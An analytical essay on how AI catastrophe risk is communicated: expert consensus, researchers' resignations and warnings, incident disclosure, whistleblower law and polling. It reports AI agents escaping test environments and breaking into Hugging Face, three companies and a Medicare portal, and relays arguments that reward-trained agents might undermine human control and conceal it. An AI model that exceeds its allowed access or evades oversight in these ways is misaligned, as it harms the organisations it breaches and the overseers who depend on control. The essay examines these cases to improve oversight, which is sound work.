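If everything continued at 65% of that pace, the events of December 2027, about 33 months after publication, would happen after about 51 months, in mid-2029. That calculation is crude because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. A modest delay could mean that the acceleration starts a little later or that it doesn't happen.

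The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and it is easier to be generous about whether a qualitative prediction is "on track" than about a test score. But they published a figure that suggested they had expected progress too soon, which most people who make confident predictions about AI have not done. Their predictions for 2025 were mostly about what AI would be able to do. Like the tournament's near-term questions, they provide almost no evidence about whether a later system would want to kill anyone. On that question, the forecasters found some common ground in a joint statement with the critics who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, but the larger dispute remains.

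### Telling people what experts agree on

In experiments on other subjects, telling people that experts agree has changed their estimates of that agreement more than their own beliefs. Most of these experiments concern climate change, where about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming but much of the public thinks the share is far lower. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Hearing about the consensus raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. Their own belief in the scientific claim rose by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 55th percentile.

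Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message corrected people's guesses about scientists and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it. It didn't directly increase their support for public action.

Consensus messages can affect behaviour when people badly misjudge the consensus and the action is simple. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. Telling people the real figure raised vaccination by around four percentage points, and the effect lasted for months.

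This probably doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk from AI, because there is no consensus to report. An accurate message would be something like "about half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment." That might worry people who had assumed that researchers all dismiss the idea, and reassure people who had assumed that they all expect to die. Both reactions would be sensible, but they would cancel out in an experiment that measured only the average. This may be one reason the argument from expert opinion did so badly in AI Impacts' polls. Field found that AI experts responded slightly more favourably to passages backed by well-known experts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

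The climate message is also stronger evidence than a survey of AI researchers, because climate scientists reached their consensus after decades of measurements that could have proved them wrong. AI surveys mostly collect judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and many of those judgements may come from the same few books and essays. The interim safety report states that expert opinion "cannot replace research".

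AI researchers largely agree on some narrower claims. The 2025 safety report found broad consensus that the AI systems of the time couldn't escape human control, and 72% of respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Publicizing the first finding could correct people who overestimate how alarmed researchers were about those systems, and publicizing the second could correct people who think researchers are unconcerned about safety. The first finding needs a date, because a consensus about the systems of 2024 can mislead people about those of 2026.

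Even a real consensus may achieve little. In one of the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews, David Krueger pointed out that scientists have agreed about climate change for 40 or 50 years without the world taking effective coordinated action.

### Hidden dissent and borrowed framing

Critics worry that joint reports manufacture agreement. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's members say that their July 2026 report represents "a broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes this approach for smoothing over the disagreements the panel was supposed to record. The criticism is fair at least for the executive summary's passage on catastrophic risks, which warns that reliable ways to control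 highly autonomous systems are lacking but doesn't mention that experts disagree about how dangerous this is.

Recording every objection can also mislead readers. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing the claims most economists accepted from the ones that divided them. A panel that printed one dissenter's note beside the view of the other 39 members could have the same effect. On loss of control, though, the disagreement extends well beyond one dissenter, so leaving it out is the bigger mistake.

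The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel include notes of dissenting opinions in its reports, and that an advisory council be able to change the reports' wording by a two-thirds vote. Publishing vote counts would let readers see how large a minority was. But a council that exists partly to win political support might vote down a finding because it is inconvenient, and the scientists would have to defend a text they hadn't written.

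Other critics think the organisers' outlook shapes a joint text before anyone votes on it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares official definitions of AI since 2019. In the earliest, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, people define a system's objectives. The UN panel's version describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and omits the people who build them. He argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk directs attention to what machines might do and away from the companies that choose to make them that way.

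The definitions did change, as anyone can check. Salvaggio's explanation is more speculative, because 40 people wrote the report and he offers no evidence about who drafted the definition. The panel also names human decisions elsewhere, including in a line Salvaggio praises, which calls design and deployment decisions "the primary drivers of harm". And a company can be fully responsible for a system it can't control, so worrying about loss of control doesn't excuse the company.

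These replies don't refute his broader point that the choice of what to cover affects readers as much as the wording does. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the safety report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They had a reasonable excuse, since the UN panel was going to cover the broader concerns. But a minister who reads only the safety report will see a list of dangers that fits the worries of people who fear advanced AI better than those of people who object to how companies use it now. A footnote for dissenters can't fix that because footnotes comment on what is in the text, so sceptics and critics of present-day AI would need a say in which topics the report covers.

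## What researchers and laboratories disclose, and how the public responded

Joint reports have to rely mostly on what AI companies and their staff choose to reveal. In two important sets of disclosures in 2026, employees said publicly how much they feared their own technology, and companies admitted that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

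On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September.

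In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Coxon considers the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He thinks it is too weak because researchers who see the dangers carry on, believing that a rival would otherwise get ahead. He also thinks private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

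Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon within about a day. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He later explained that he considers present chatbots a low extinction risk but worries about systems that improve themselves, International Business Times reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

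Paul Christiano gave the most detailed reasons. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He expects companies to fully automate AI research within several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve their own successors, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade did. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. Chivers notes that Christiano had long expected gradual, manageable progress. His warning is therefore more informative than one from someone who has always expected a sudden takeoff.

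In a podcast published on 16 November, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, took this as an estimate of about 10%. But if one compares small probabilities by their ratio, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so Christiano's September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%. He had probably become more worried, since he cited hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI systems as a reason, but his remark doesn't show how much more.

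Geoffrey Hinton thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate is reasonable and told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's numbers have no basis in science or research. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he isn't predicting anything and gives a number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, much as one might warn a passenger that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over.

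If Hinton says 10% to signal that the risk is serious, he means something different from a forecaster who says 10%. A forecaster who learned something reassuring would lower her estimate, but a person who uses the number to signal seriousness has little reason to change it. Journalists often average catastrophe estimates from interviews, which mixes the two kinds of statement.

### Which claims outsiders can check

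Heidy Khlaaf's objection that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim applies to some of these statements much more than others. Marks wrote that AI models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. Outsiders could check this, and the companies concerned have confirmed it. Outsiders can also check whether Anthropic has published a plan for aligning superintelligence and ask critics whether it would work.

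Coxon's claim about what executives say in private is testimony, and outsiders have access only to what the executives say in public. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but that doesn't quite confirm that executives hide this belief. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", so he can't have been hiding much of his worry unless his private estimate is far higher, though other executives may be less frank.

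Understatement can also be hard to tell from honest uncertainty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that people should discuss AI risk in a "sober, fact-based" way and acknowledge uncertainty, and he lists ways his own concerns could be wrong. Coxon might see that as softening the message for the press. Amodei could reply that he really is as uncertain as he sounds.

An anonymous survey inside the companies would help settle this. Investigators could ask staff at every level for their own catastrophe estimate and for the estimate they would give a journalist. If their own estimates were usually higher, Coxon would be right about understatement. Comparing junior staff with executives would test Marks's claim about seniority. The companies would have to let outsiders run the survey, since employees might not trust their own managers with the answers.

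Hubinger's estimate can't be checked in either of these ways, and waiting helps very little. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The first then gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so ten years of survival would favour the second person by only 1.1 to 1. Khlaaf is right that this is a poor test. But Christiano's argument includes claims that can be tested much sooner, such as his statement in November that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as superintelligence, and a reader commenting on his September statement had already asked what the term means.

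Eric Xing wants a chain of physical evidence, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project offered one link in Scripps News. Larsen said a much smarter AI could trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus, since researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Experimenters could test a harmless version of this by planting an error in a model's instructions and measuring how often scientists follow them without noticing it. That would replace speculation about this step with a measurement, but it would not settle Xing's other doubts, such as whether the virus would work.

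Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, has a more personal explanation for the warnings. He thinks making a computer do something new is such a profound experience that it tempts people to expect limitless progress. He may be right, but programmers who felt that temptation could still be right about AI, so it is a reason to examine their evidence more carefully rather than ignore it.

### How long the companies took

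The break-ins have dates, which makes them easier to study than the warnings. The table lists the main steps in three cases from 2026. Medicare is the American government's health insurance programme for older people.

| Incident | When it happened | What followed | Time until those affected knew who was responsible or were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by unknown agents on 16 July. OpenAI finds on 20 July that its own agents did it and says so publicly on 21 July. Independent reports follow on 26 August. | 9–10 days |
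| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learns of it on 10 September. | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic finds the breaches on 24 July, notifies the organisations on 27 July and tells the public on 30 July. | About 3–4 months for the earliest |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened fairly quickly once they knew. OpenAI took a day to tell the public, and Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations and another three to publish. Most of the delay came before anyone at the companies had noticed. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI asked it whether it had been affected. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging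 Face had already cancelled them.

For Medicare, the two dates don't show how much of the 84 days was slow detection and how much was slow reporting. This matters because a legal deadline for reporting helps only if a company knows about a problem and keeps quiet. Finding the problem sooner requires better monitoring.

Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own breaches without OpenAI's announcement. It began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) published its statement, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that news of OpenAI's incident prompted the review. Within a day, Anthropic had found breaches that it had missed since April. This is better evidence for open communication than most of the studies of persuasion, because one company's disclosure led another to learn something true about its own systems.

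Silence from other companies is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong there, since they may not have looked. The Los Angeles Times reported a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026. Some of the rise could come from companies searching their records after July, so the count may not be a direct measure of how AI behaviour has changed.

### Results that embarrass the company

Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This requires companies to publish unfavourable results, with enough information for readers to judge how common the problem is. Anthropic did this fairly well in July. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the company reported checking 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and finding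 six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Without that rate, readers who knew about the three breaches might think such behaviour was routine. The rate alone could also mislead them, because a single run can do a lot of damage.

In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report alongside a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's own report traces the behaviour behind the attack to May (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). The outside reviewers were therefore well placed to explain how the agents had worked together, but not to judge whether OpenAI should have noticed the problem two months earlier, which is the more awkward question for the company. Reviewers are more useful when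 they can choose which period to examine, even if they write a shorter report.

Early accounts also contain mistakes. Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal data, then added findings about customers' content on 27 July. It later corrected what it had said about how long the attack lasted and, on 30 July, about which outside parties were involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the first notice as appropriately tentative given what the company knew then. This seems right, because if people treat every correction as proof of a cover-up, companies will wait until they are certain, and the people affected will find out later.

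California began to build a system of outside checks on AI in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The auditors' value will depend on how much access companies give them, because they can't report on tests they never see.

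### Confidence, reasons and interests

Christiano's statement is a good example of how to disclose a worrying belief. He specifies the outcome, the period and the probability, and explains his reasons. He says the numbers express his subjective beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and he doesn't claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. A reader can disagree with a particular step, for instance by doubting that automated researchers would speed up progress so much. Hubinger's short post gave readers a number but very little reasoning to dispute.

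Far fewer people read longer explanations. Coxon reached an enormous audience with seven posts, and he could have kept them short while linking to a fuller argument in which he stated how confident he was in each part. The editors of Axios relayed the Anthropic warnings but told readers that such vague statements are "impossible to validate or appraise". A fuller argument would have addressed at least part of that complaint.

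People who speak about AI risk should also declare what they stand to gain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some critics called Hubinger's post calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, while others saw it as a blunder. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He does still hold shares in OpenAI, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about the later effects of competition. That admission weakens his case a little but makes him more believable, since someone trying only to frighten people would have left it out.

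Christiano's interests are more complicated. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, now sits on the nonprofit's board and observes the board of its commercial arm, and advises the American government on technology. Christiano said in November that he was speaking as a private citizen. Sceptics have interests too. Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Knowing these interests doesn't show who is right, but it lets readers give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as a board member's opinion that his own company isn't on track.

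Share offerings may lead AI companies to describe risks unusually carefully. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main risks in a prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that for OpenAI and Anthropic these could include existential risks. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so executives have a reason not to hide dangers in it. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a mention of extinction would reveal little about how likely the executives think it is.

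### Legal protection for staff

Employees know things that no prospectus or audit covers, but they can lose a lot by speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. A month later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

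California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

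The Californian act would probably not have helped Coxon. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and his job was to train models. It protects reports to officials and managers but not posts on X. He was also warning about where a race might lead, which would be hard to call a specific danger. Older laws protect many more workers, but mainly when they report something illegal, and it is usually legal to build a technology that might one day be dangerous.

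A wider law could protect anyone at an AI company who reports a serious risk in good faith to a regulator, whatever their job. Protecting every public statement would be harder to justify, because employees could then reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods and claim they were giving a warning. Even a good law against retaliation wouldn't remove the financial pressure, such as the shares Coxon gave up by resigning early.

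The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Because the deadline runs from discovery, such a rule could not have shortened the months Anthropic took to notice its breaches.

### What to keep back

Some information is so dangerous that even a strong supporter of openness should withhold it. The unilateralist's curse makes this more pressing, because one careless employee or laboratory can release what all the others have withheld. Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because the methods are too easy to steal. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If he is right, a company that published its best methods to prove its openness could help a less careful rival catch up.

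In software security, the usual compromise is that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company responsible first, gives it a fixed period to make repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. The owner of the vulnerable system hears at the start and only the public waits, whereas the American government did not hear about the Medicare access for 84 days.

The same approach could work for AI incidents. A company would tell the people affected at once, announce soon afterwards what kind of harm had occurred, and withhold the method until others could defend themselves. Christiano's remark about intruders, for example, is a useful warning that contains no instructions. But companies can also use security as an excuse to hide mistakes. An outside reviewer with full access could check each deletion and say publicly whether it concealed a dangerous detail or merely an embarrassing one.

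### Whether public opinion moved

Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, in the week after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Given a choice, 48% thought AI was good enough and wanted development paused, while 31% wanted it to continue.

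These answers are hard to compare with researchers' estimates. "Moderate risk" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The question was also about AI destroying humanity at any time, rather than by a certain date. Someone who says it is almost certain that AI *could* do this may only mean that it's possible.

The pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. About half of respondents thought they do, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Most of those with an opinion therefore agreed with Coxon, who had said the fears were "not a marketing stunt".

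To show whether an event changed opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after it. Two American organisations have repeated general questions about AI since 2023. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good |
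|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |

Pew's figure had been only 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Concern rose quickly in 2023 and then stayed almost level for two years, even though famous researchers kept warning about extinction. Gallup's figure fell over the same period. A person can be uneasy about AI in daily life and still think it does as much good as harm, so we can't infer the trend on one question from the trend on the other. Neither question mentions extinction. All these polls were taken before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so they provide a baseline for judging later changes but can't show what effect those events had.

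Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) wrote that the 36 hours after Coxon's posts showed how fast public opinion was moving. Its main evidence was how many views the posts had received and how politicians and companies had reacted. But view counts don't measure public opinion, because one person can account for several views, people outside the United States are counted too, and someone may read a warning and dismiss it. A repeat of Politico's poll could detect real change if the share of people who see at least a moderate risk moved by more than about three percentage points, the margin of error for comparing two polls of that size.

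Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the warnings. Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken of a frightening phase of AI development a few days before Coxon resigned, and Christiano published his statement the day after the resignation. The hack of Hugging Face had been in the news since July. By the time Politico's poll came out, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown, while President Trump had played down the danger. People who became more worried in those two weeks might not know which of these was the reason.

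If a survey was under way on the evening of 8 September, pollsters could narrow this down by comparing people who answered just before Coxon's posts with people who answered a day or two after. Slow trends such as the dislike of data centres would hardly change in that time, so a sudden jump would point to that week's news. The comparison wouldn't separate Coxon's effect from Hubinger's or Christiano's. It could also mislead if people who answer promptly differ from those who need reminders, so the pollsters would have to check that the two groups were otherwise alike.

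A randomised experiment would isolate the effect of the posts, as the experiments with articles and headlines did for other messages. But it would not measure what happens when a warning is on every news programme and friends are discussing it. Using the two methods together would give a better answer than using either alone.

Pollsters could learn more by asking what people understood as well as how worried they were. They could ask whether Hubinger's 10% referred to today's chatbots or to future systems, and whether it was a measurement or one person's estimate. If people who had followed the news answered correctly more often than people who hadn't, the public would at least have learned what the warnings meant.
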